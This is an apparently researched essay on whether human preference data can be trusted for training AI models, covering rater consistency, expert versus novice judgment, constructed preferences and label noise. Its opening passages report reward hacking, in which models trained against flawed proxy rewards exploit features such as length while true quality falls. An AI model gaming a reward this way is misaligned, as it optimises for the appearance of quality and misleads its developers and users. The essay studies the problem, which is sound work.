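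Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model during training. Under a standard method, the proxy's accuracy on the model's current answers fell toward 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the scores it gave kept rising. On a benchmark of general instructions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat human-written answers 37.8% of the time before this training and 26.9% afterwards. On summarizing posts, a model of the same size improved from 27.3% to 66.9%. A flawed proxy can therefore improve a model considerably before making it worse, and training sometimes ends before that happens.

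The decline can be much steeper when the proxy measures surface features. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that scored length, citations and legal wording. The model's answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the maximum length. Over the second half of training, the proxy score averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

Unlike these researchers, a developer whose raters share a proxy has no gold score to check against. She could collect fresh comparisons on the model's new answers, which would help if the reward model had misread the raters. But if the raters themselves are judging by length, they will just prefer the longer answers again. Training several reward models doesn't solve the problem either. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such ensembles still exploit a spurious feature when all the models agree on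 it.

### Three groups and a circle

When raters take "helpful" to mean different things, their combined preferences can form a cycle. Suppose somebody who has just lost their job asks a model for help, and it gives three answers, A, B and C. One third of the raters take "helpful" to mean informative and rank the answers A, B, C. Another third take it to mean supportive and rank them B, C, A. The rest take it to mean actionable and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

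The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B with two thirds of the votes. The first and second groups prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In this situation, known as Condorcet's paradox, the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three answers the same score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model orders answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that each one wins. Here each answer wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, for an average of half. Equal scores predict an even split on every pair, but the actual splits are all 67 to 33. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the raters had no preference,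 even though every rater had a firm one.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no circle, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A different scoring rule wouldn't help, because any model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. When the researchers divided raters at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the divisions produced a circle. Under their assumptions, at least one circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

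A circle is a useful warning sign, but its absence proves little. If more than half of the raters share one meaning, the majority follows their ranking and no circle appears. Noise can also produce circles. If raters toss a coin for each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a developer needs many judgments on each pair before a circle is strong evidence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a subtler sign of mixed criteria in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, where each choice was about only one of the two. They trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices, but only 0.53 for the two sets together. An ordinary reward model trained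 only on the harmlessness choices predicted the helpfulness choices correctly 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers already knew that this data had two criteria. If raters privately read one instruction in two ways, researchers would be able to tell from a low figure that something was missing, but they would need other evidence to identify it.

### What a developer can test

Agreement between raters is probably the most natural thing to check, and agreement above one half rules out pure guessing, since two people tossing coins agree half the time. But agreement alone never rules out a shared proxy, because a developer calculates it by comparing the raters' choices with one another, without using the criterion. If each of two raters picks A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This depends on how far apart A and B are and on how large σ is, but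 not on whether that distance is in honesty or in length. Raters judging something else could therefore reach any level of agreement that raters judging honesty could reach.

Asking the same rater again has a similar limitation. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found a lot of inconsistency in existing feedback data, recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing their order. But they warn that none of these checks can detect a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in an unintended way. To find such raters, they suggest comparing how different groups respond to the same items, or interviewing raters about what they took the word to mean.

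To detect a shared proxy, the developer needs information from outside the group. She can ask experts to judge a random sample of pairs. If the proxy matches the criterion 70% of the time, ten pairs will almost certainly reveal it, because the chance that it agrees with the experts on all ten is about 3%. If it matches 95% of the time, that chance is about 60%, so the proxy would probably go undetected. Training could then push the model toward the kind of answer on which the proxy fails.

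A more efficient method is to look for pairs in which the proxy and the criterion conflict, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The ripe Fuerte avocado and the hard Hass were such a pair. But to construct one, somebody has to know which answer is right and have some idea of what the raters may be judging by instead.

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat items: the same rater judges the same pair later | Noise, if choices flip in both directions; drift, if enough time has passed and the changes mostly favor one feature | A proxy that the rater sticks to; mixed meanings, if each rater is steady |
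| Reversed order: the two answers swap places | Noise; a habit of picking whichever answer comes first | A proxy that belongs to the answer, such as length; slow drift; mixed meanings |
| Agreement between raters | Noise and mixed meanings, without telling them apart | A shared proxy; drift that affects all raters alike |
| Circular choices | Some mixed meanings, if there are at least three rankings; noise, if the circles vanish with more judgments | A shared proxy on a single scale; mixed meanings, if most raters share one of them; drift, in most cases |
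| Agreement with experts | Noise; a proxy that the experts don't share; drift, if experts check samples from different dates; mixed meanings, if only some raters match the experts | A proxy that the experts share, or one that rarely fails in the sample |
| Pairs where proxy and criterion conflict | A shared proxy; mixed meanings, if raters split into steady groups | A proxy that nobody has thought of; noise, which can look like a half-followed proxy; drift, unless such pairs recur over time |

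## What do raters without the concept compare instead?

To find out what people do without a concept, researchers need raters who clearly lack it and raters who clearly have it. Calculus is a suitable subject because mathematicians know what it means for a function to be continuous, and most people who gave up mathematics at school don't. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) had both groups compare the same pieces of work, which is probably as close as anyone has come to a direct test.

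### Nine people who had never studied calculus

The work came from a first-year university course. Students had fifteen minutes and one side of paper to describe a function of x and y, including whether it was continuous. The function was not continuous. At x = 1, for example, it equals −1 for every negative y and jumps to 1 when y reaches zero. A student who wrote that it was continuous everywhere was wrong, however well the answer read.

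The researchers analyzed comparisons of 168 answers. The raters were 20 experts (lecturers and postgraduates in mathematics), 193 of the students, and nine social science postgraduates who had never taken a calculus class. Everyone saw two answers at a time and, without a mark scheme, picked the one they thought showed better "conceptual understanding". The nine novices attended a half-hour workshop on the website and practiced by ranking three answers, but nobody taught them any calculus.

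Jones and Alcock turned each group's choices into a scale, using a formula similar to Bradley-Terry. They also randomly split the experts and the students into two groups each, to see how well raters of the same kind agreed with each other.

| Raters | Correlation with experts | Internal reliability of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.86 (one group with the other) | 0.93 and 0.89 |
| Students | 0.77 | 0.73 and 0.86 |
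| Novices | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The nine novices, who knew no calculus, did better than the researchers had expected. If the scores follow a bell curve, two scales that correlate at 0.86 rank a random pair of answers in the same order about 83% of the time. This falls to 78% at a correlation of 0.77 and 72% at 0.64. The novices, at 72%, were therefore only about eleven percentage points behind a second panel of mathematicians, at 83%.

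When a researcher later interviewed three of the novices, they cited only presentation to justify their choices. One preferred an answer because its author had "used diagrams more clearly", and admitted not really understanding the mathematics. An expert also admired an illustration, but criticized the other answer in the pair for calling the function continuous at every point. A student liked the layout of one answer and thought the other was more accurate.

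Jones and Alcock also checked whether the novices might have judged the answers by length. They used the file size of each scanned page as a rough measure of length, and it correlated at 0.45 with both the novices' and the experts' rankings. Longer answers tended to be better, so a rater who preferred them would often have been right.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. If the two rankings had nothing else in common, they would correlate at only about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.45). Neatness, layout and diagrams may account for the rest. The novices may also have noticed something closer to understanding, such as whether an explanation was coherent, without being able to put it into words. Three interviews aren't enough to rule that out.

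Presentation was a good proxy here because students who understood the function also tended to set out their answers well. They were writing for mathematicians, whose ranking decided their grades. If they had known that the novices' ranking would decide their grades instead, some would surely have spent their fifteen minutes on the diagrams, and presentation would have become a less accurate proxy, as length does during training. Other proxies are misleading from the start. For instance, untrained people do worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones.

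The student raters had part of the concept, and some of them had it wrong. One complained that at least half of the answers called the function continuous everywhere, and worried that the people who wrote them would mark correct answers down. These raters resemble Burge's arthritis patient, who rightly believed he had arthritis in his fingers but also thought he had it in his thigh. Students also preferred their own answer all 29 times the website happened to show it to them, and the researchers discarded these judgments.

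In a follow-up, Jones and Sirl (2017, *Peer assessment of mathematical understanding using comparative judgement*) asked students to rate, from 0 to 4, how much different factors had influenced their choices. Accuracy came first, at 3.42, and the quantity of ink was near the bottom, at 1.62. This is encouraging, although people don't always know what influences them, and few would admit that the quantity of ink did. One student reported comparing most answers with their own because nobody had told them the right one, so that student judged accuracy by whether an answer agreed with theirs.

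### The most consistent raters

The novices' scale had the highest internal reliability of all, at 0.97, but the figure is less impressive than it looks.

Jones and Alcock had only one group of novices, so they couldn't check whether another nine people would have produced the same ranking. The novices also made more than a hundred choices each, while the analysis used only about a dozen from each student, and it is easier for nine people to be consistent than for a hundred.

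The larger problem is that the website paired the answers adaptively, using earlier results to match answers that seemed close in quality. This saves time, because comparing the best answer with the worst reveals little. But if all the raters choose at random, an answer that wins its first few comparisons by luck will then meet other lucky winners, and beating half of those looks like a sign of real quality. The scores drift apart, and a wider spread of scores raises the reliability statistic. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

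Every group used the same system, so this doesn't obviously explain why the novices came out ahead of the experts, but it may still have favored the novices. The researchers analyzed each half of the experts separately, which partly breaks the link between earlier results and later pairs, but analyzed the novices' choices as a single set. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, cite earlier findings that the statistic can also be too high when raters judge by different standards. So the 0.97 doesn't prove that the nine novices all judged by the same standard.

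The correlation of 0.64 is more trustworthy because, according to Jones and Sirl, adaptive pairing seems to have little effect on the final scores.

Experts' rankings can also reach a reliability of 0.97. *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays* (Whitehouse, 2013) reports that figure for 23 geography teachers and examiners who compared 564 essays about flood management, also with adaptive pairing. They wrote a short note after most of their choices. They weren't given the mark scheme, but they knew its language from their work and mostly used it to describe what the essays showed about geography. These notes, not the reliability, showed that they were judging geography.

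### Poets and students

In the calculus experiment, the novices' proxy produced a ranking close to the experts', but this doesn't always happen. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten published poets and 106 college students to rate the creativity of 205 poems from 1 to 6. The poems were "SciFaiku" (haiku about science fiction) that other students had written in about ten minutes. Those students were shown examples, including "on blackhole's edge / indecision / drifts me in". The researchers didn't define creativity and told raters to rely on their own sense of it.

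The students' average ratings correlated with the poets' at only 0.216. If the students had been judging the same thing as the poets, only less reliably, averaging a hundred students' ratings should have brought the result much closer to the poets' ratings.

Two students chosen at random agreed only slightly in their ratings. The students' reliability as a group was 0.935, higher than the poets' 0.832, but only because there were ten times as many students. When Kaufman and colleagues adjusted the figures to ten raters per group, reliability was 0.804 for the poets and 0.575 for the students. The average of so many students was still stable, so they weren't simply guessing.

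Kaufman and colleagues concluded that the students shared a standard of their own, but they didn't ask anyone for reasons, so it is unclear what the standard was. One clue comes from an earlier study they discuss, in which experts and interested non-experts judged art by students. The two groups' ratings were correlated for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality, perhaps because most people can recognize an unusual picture but only some can recognize a well-made one.

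A rater can be useful without being a published poet. Kaufman and colleagues mention earlier research in which gifted high school students with a strong interest in creative writing agreed fairly well with experts. In a later review, *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) suggest that novices may be poor judges of creativity but that "quasi-experts" may be an acceptable compromise.

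### Translators with and without a list of errors

Translation quality is less open to argument than whether the poets were right, because a translation that changes a sentence's meaning is worse even if the reader doesn't notice.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had several groups rate a mix of human translations and output from leading systems in a 2020 translation competition. Crowd workers and professional translators separately scored each passage from 0 to 6. Other professionals highlighted each error, labeled it using a detailed list of types (mistranslation, omission, awkward style and so on), and marked how serious it was. The penalty was usually five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

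For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. The professionals who used the same simple scale ranked every human translation above every machine, both in this language pair and from English into German, and so did the professionals with the list.

One of the German translations suggests that the crowd workers were comparing how literal the translations were. Linguists had made it by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could, changing both the words and the sentence structure. The crowd workers ranked it below two of the machines, but both groups of professionals ranked it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. Literalness is a reasonable proxy for quality when the less literal translation is a mistake,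 but it fails when a skilled translator has found a better way to say something.

The professionals had expertise, and some also had an explicit list of what counts as an error. The expertise seems to have mattered more. Freitag and colleagues report that the gap between humans and machines was more visible with the list, but the two methods use different units. Relative to the differences among the machines, the gap was about the same size with both methods. In Chinese to English, the gap between the lower-rated human translation and the best machine was 1.9 times the gap between the best and worst machines when scored on the simple scale, and 1.7 times when scored with the list.

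The list made more difference to ratings of individual passages, where the correlation between the two groups of professionals was only about 0.5, even though their overall rankings mostly agreed. Raters giving preference feedback also judge individual answers, so experts' agreement on average should give a developer little reassurance. Freitag and colleagues didn't give the list to any crowd workers, so their results don't show whether an explicit concept can make up for a lack of expertise.

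Experts can also miss the difference between human and machine translation if they don't see enough of the text. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professional translators which of two English translations of a Chinese news text was more accurate. When they saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%.

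In one article, the machine translated the name of the same event as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Raters who saw only one of those sentences couldn't notice the inconsistency. They had the concept of an accurate translation, but like the people who watched the robot hand, they couldn't see what they needed to apply it. A developer should check what raters were shown before deciding that they lack a concept.

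Crowd workers also missed differences between human and machine-written stories that professionals noticed. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports that Karpinska and colleagues compared stories by humans with stories by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Crowd workers who rated the two kinds separately showed no preference for the human stories, while English teachers clearly preferred them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that crowd workers tend to judge such text by its form rather than its content.

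### Human and AI fiction

GPT-2 was a weak model even in 2021, and the translation systems that Freitag and colleagues studied are six years old, so we can learn little from these results about how well people can judge AI now. More recent work on fiction suggests that experts and other readers still judge differently, although the difference no longer always favors the human writer.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared passages by AI models with passages by 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs. The writers and the models got the same instructions to write up to 450 words about a given scene in the style of a given author, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood, along with twenty samples of that author's work. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers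 from an online research platform then judged pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a model, without being told which was which. The writers never judged pairs that included their own work.

For some pairs, the judges said which passage was better written. For others, they also saw the author's original passage and said which of the two was closer to it in style.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to describe the same contest with a smaller group of 131 general readers. It reports that the experts at first preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, by a majority vote of three. The general readers thought the AI passage was better written in 50 to 62% of cases, depending on the model. On style, the experts again preferred the human passages by a wide margin, while the general readers had no significant preference.

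The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. With these versions, the experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for style. The general readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time.

The experts deserve credit for changing sides. If they had simply spotted AI writing and voted against it out of loyalty, they would have been judging authorship, not quality. They did mark down passages that detection software could identify as AI, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. The fine-tuned models used fewer telltale clichés, and the software caught only 3% of their passages, compared with 97% before fine-tuning. The general readers had not penalized detectable AI writing.

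Chakrabarty and Dhillon also analyzed the reasons judges gave. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organization and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow or had moved them, without saying how. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage as a whole. This resembles the difference between the novices and the mathematicians, except that clarity and emotional force are part of what makes writing good, whereas neat diagrams aren't part of understanding calculus.

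These results all concern short passages by models from 2024. Later models may well write better without fine-tuning. If they do, the experts' early preference for human writing would be the first result to stop holding.

### Missing concept or different taste?

The general readers may have different but equally legitimate tastes from the experts, rather than lacking a concept. Kaufman and colleagues raise this possibility about their own students, noting that the People's Choice Awards and the Academy Awards often go to different films, and that a studio trying to predict ticket sales would do better to ask ordinary moviegoers. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise attribute the low agreement among their general readers to "inherently diverse tastes".

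The experts' judgments are also open to doubt. The 28 writers had been through similar programs and may have agreed because they had learned the same fashions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention that such programs used to teach "Show, don't tell" and later turned to "Find your voice". A writer trained in 1955 might have agreed with many classmates but chosen differently from a writer trained in 1975 and many of that writer's classmates.

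In the calculus experiment, a novice who prefers an answer that calls the discontinuous function continuous is making a mistake, not expressing a different taste. Taste also explains little about ratings of translations. Some readers may sincerely enjoy literal translations, but a crowd worker who overlooks a mistranslation is making an error.

Fiction is more difficult, but the question about style helps to separate the two explanations. Asking which passage sounds more like Margaret Atwood, with a passage of hers on the screen, is different from asking which one the reader likes. If the general readers had differed from the experts only in taste, they should have agreed with them about style and disagreed about quality. In the first round they disagreed about both, which suggests that they had trouble recognizing what made an author's style distinctive, at least when both passages were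 imperfect imitations. In the second round they mostly agreed with the experts, so they had some ability to recognize it.

The objection is much stronger when the question is which passage was better written. Nobody told the readers what to base the comparison on, and those who chose clarity made a sensible choice. If a developer wants to please readers like these, the right data are their preferences rather than those of a panel of novelists.

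Burge's example of a patient who accepts his doctor's correction suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. Suppose a reader is told that the line they found moving is a cliché. If they say "Oh, I hadn't noticed" and switch to the other passage, they cared about the same thing as the expert but had missed it. If they say they know it's a cliché and like it anyway, they have a different taste. None of these experiments gave lay judges the chance to respond to such a correction.

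The experts did get something like that chance a few weeks after the judging, when Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them when they had preferred AI passages. Some began to question their criteria for good writing. Others decided that the point of writing was the process and intention behind it, not the quality of the result. They had learned who wrote the passages but nothing new about the text itself, so it is hard to call this a correction. Even the experts' concept of good writing seems to have been less settled than their agreement had suggested.

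A developer who decides to follow lay taste still has to find out whether lay readers share one. In the first round, the general readers' agreement about quality had a kappa of 0.08, which means that two of them chose the same passage only about 55% of the time. The experts' kappa was 0.41. The general readers' average lean toward AI over thousands of judgments was far too consistent to be chance, but it is very little help in predicting what any one of them would choose. Like the raters who disagreed about "helpful", the readers may have had firm but different tastes or no real preference, and a developer could find out which only by showing them the same passages again.

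## Are the preferences in feedback datasets stable from one asking to the next?

In the late 1950s, survey researchers interviewed the same Americans several times, about two years apart, and asked them the same political questions. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), argued that much of the public had no opinion to report.

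The figure of 13 could arise if 6 of the 20 people hold a firm view and the other 14 answer at random. The 6 would always repeat their answers, and 7 of the 14 would repeat theirs by chance. More than half of the people who look consistent would then have no view.

Converse had a better reason than low agreement to suspect that people were guessing. Their answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the more recent answers should have been the better predictor. Converse could explain the pattern by dividing the public into people whose opinions never changed and people who answered at random. This model fit almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, on which fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real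 opinion. It fit the other questions a little less well, perhaps because a few people had changed their minds.

Psychologists and political scientists now call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a non-attitude. Unstable answers could also come from bad questions. Converse checked this by picking out people who had brought up an issue without prompting, and found that their answers about it were much more stable, so the questions worked for people who cared about the subject. Other researchers later argued that such data better fit a model of measurement error, in which people have opinions but surveys measure them badly. A changed answer alone doesn't show whether the person had no view or a vague one.

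### Preferences made on the spot

Someone can fully understand a choice and still have no settled preference. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic describes an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets won 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

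Slovic argues that naming a price draws people's attention to the amounts of money, so they start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough downward for the poor odds. When they choose between bets, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Slovic calls such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them when asked rather than reporting a ranking they already had.

The gamblers had the concepts of money and chance, but no fixed way to trade one against the other. A rater may likewise know what accuracy and warmth are, but not how much accuracy to give up for a warmer answer. This rater could favor accuracy on Monday and warmth on Thursday without misunderstanding either.

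Constructed preferences may not last long. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shift as they make a decision, but that these shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. A rater who sees the same pair of responses again later that day may have to construct a new preference.

Economists tried to eliminate the preference reversals with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but mostly failed. According to Slovic, they eventually succeeded in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Developers could give raters repetition and feedback, but raters might then learn to be consistent without learning what they prefer.

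### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, gives a reason to show raters answers side by side. He asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary tended to offer more, about $24 compared with $20, though this difference could have been due to chance.

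Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so students who saw only one dictionary had little besides the cover to judge it by. Students who saw both could tell that 20,000 entries was better than 10,000 without knowing whether either number was good.

A second experiment is closer to what a rater faces in an unfamiliar field. Students set salaries for programmers who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 10 KY programs and had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5, while the other had written 70 programs and had an average of 3.0. Students who saw only one candidate mostly had little idea how much experience the number of programs represented, and those who saw the one with better grades offered more. Students who saw both tended to favor the more experienced candidate. They still had no standard for judging experience in KY, but comparing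 the candidates let them take it into account.

The same could happen with two answers about a tax deduction. A rater may not know from one answer whether mentioning three exceptions to the rule is thorough or skimpy, but will notice if the other answer mentions none. This helps only if the rater knows that relevant exceptions make an answer better. Comparing the answers also makes a difference in length easier to see, so it can lead raters to rely more on a proxy such as length, as well as on the criterion itself.

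Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many reversals of this kind. It isn't always clear that comparing the options gives the better answer. In one experiment Hsee describes, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. When they saw two settlements together, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor to $500 each. When they saw one at a time, most rated the equal split higher. The comparison made the extra $100 obvious, but people who judged the settlements separately may have cared more about fairness, so it is hard to say which group was mistaken.

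People choosing between options also tend to favor the attribute they consider most important. Slovic reports that 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. Choosing the program that saves more lives is easier to justify than weighing lives against cost. Raters who must choose between a safer answer and a more useful one may likewise favor whichever attribute they consider more important.

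### The same rater, twice

In most feedback datasets, no rater sees the same item twice, so nobody can check whether the rater would answer the same way again. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that allow an approximate check. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are. Both use scales of about 100 points.

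To find near-repeats, the researchers used a model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They paired requests that the same rater had scored if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical texts have a similarity of 1). They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

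One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests involve defeating safety systems, but "maximize reactor power output" might sound like good engineering to someone who doesn't know that boron slows the reaction.

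Nearly a quarter of the raters scored these two requests more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. We would expect this difference if raters' scores depend more on wording when they don't understand the subject. But the Goldman Sachs questions both had an average harm score of about 6, which left less room for disagreement, and two pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

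The overall rates also exaggerate the inconsistency. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies. In the others, the raters may have given different scores because one reply was better. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers considered three pairs equivalent and thought one request was more harmful in each of the other four. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" scores came from raters who correctly scored the more harmful request higher. If we count only clear reversals of the expected order and gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests, the inconsistency rate falls from 35.7% to 11.6%. Even this figure depends on one researcher's judgment about which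 requests were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to work out why raters had changed their scores in 44 PRISM cases where the request, the reply and the model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly response to "Hello". They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

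These labels are largely the researchers' interpretation. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't imagine a stable preference anyone might have about the content, so it isn't surprising that every case involving a greeting or similar small talk got that label. In PRISM, people also see several models' replies to an opening message at once. A greeting that scored 100 next to three dull ones might score much lower next to three better ones, for the same reason that a music dictionary with 10,000 entries looks worse beside one with 20,000.

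### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half did. If inconsistent raters are also more lenient, their errors won't cancel out.

The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels included only the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they included only the less consistent half. Together that is 28 flips across the 150 requests in PluriHarms, so the published figure seems to combine the two. Keeping only the more consistent raters would then flip about 11% of verdicts.

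This part of the study also measures inconsistency without repeating items. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random selections of that rater's scores. On this measure, a rater who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm looks more consistent than one who gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about how to help a friend, even though the second rater has drawn a sensible distinction. So the stricter raters may have had steadier standards, or they may just have judged by topic.

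Both datasets consist mainly of scores for single items rather than choices between two. Someone who scores a reply 87 and later 54 may have become stricter about every reply, in which case they would still choose the same one from any pair. The eye doctors similarly disagreed about labels but largely agreed about the order. Ghafouri and colleagues have shown that raters' scores can be unstable, but a developer would have to show raters the same pairs again to find out whether their choices are equally unstable.

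### Choices that raters never made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people on the research platform Prolific each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. After some choices, a new page displayed the chosen answer and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page displayed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a swap. Earlier experiments had found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

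Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none of theirs. One rater had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The rater praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

These raters may have had real preferences and still missed the swaps. The page didn't label the answer as A or B, and the other answer was no longer there for comparison. To notice the swap, a rater had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just chosen. A rater could fail at this despite an excellent grasp of accuracy, or succeed through good memory alone.

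Wu also checked whether the raters' explanations fit the answer they had chosen or the one swapped in. In 69 cases, or 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fit the answer they had chosen. For example, one rater praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in that answer. These raters apparently remembered their reasons but hadn't read the swapped answer closely. In another 71 cases the explanation was too vague to tell, like "Good response. I like it".

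That leaves 42 cases, or 21%, in which raters defended something specific to the answer they had rejected. These are the best evidence that their preferences were weak, but both answers may have had merits, and raters were asked for reasons in favor of the one displayed. The raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been close. Some raters may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine people who hadn't objected to any of the swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

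Wu didn't compare experts with novices. A better test for a missing concept would give the task to both groups and include both close and lopsided pairs. If mathematicians defended a false claim about a discontinuous function as readily as people who had never studied calculus, the explanation would have to be memory or attention. If only the novices defended it, a missing concept would be more likely.

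The swaps also took place after the raters had chosen, so they didn't affect the choice itself. Wu suggests that raters who don't object will corrupt the training data, but nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation. The experiment shows that people are poor at checking their earlier choices, but not that they would choose differently a second time, which Wu lists as a question for future research.

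### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu next trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the Anthropic data, after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping 10% reduced the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% reduced it by 4.5. But the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of the labels flipped for the smaller model, and 33% for a larger one.

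The Bradley-Terry formula explains how this can happen. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time. If we flip 30% of the labels at random, A still wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The gap between their scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still scores higher, so a test that only counts which answer wins will hardly detect the change.

Random flips of this kind are relatively harmless. Flips among the closest pairs, where raters are probably least certain, did much more damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the models lost nearly all of what they had learned about which answers raters preferred. A model trained with half its labels flipped at random tended to rank answers by length. When Wu used this model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, its picks were no better than random, though the scores it gave them kept rising with the number of answers.

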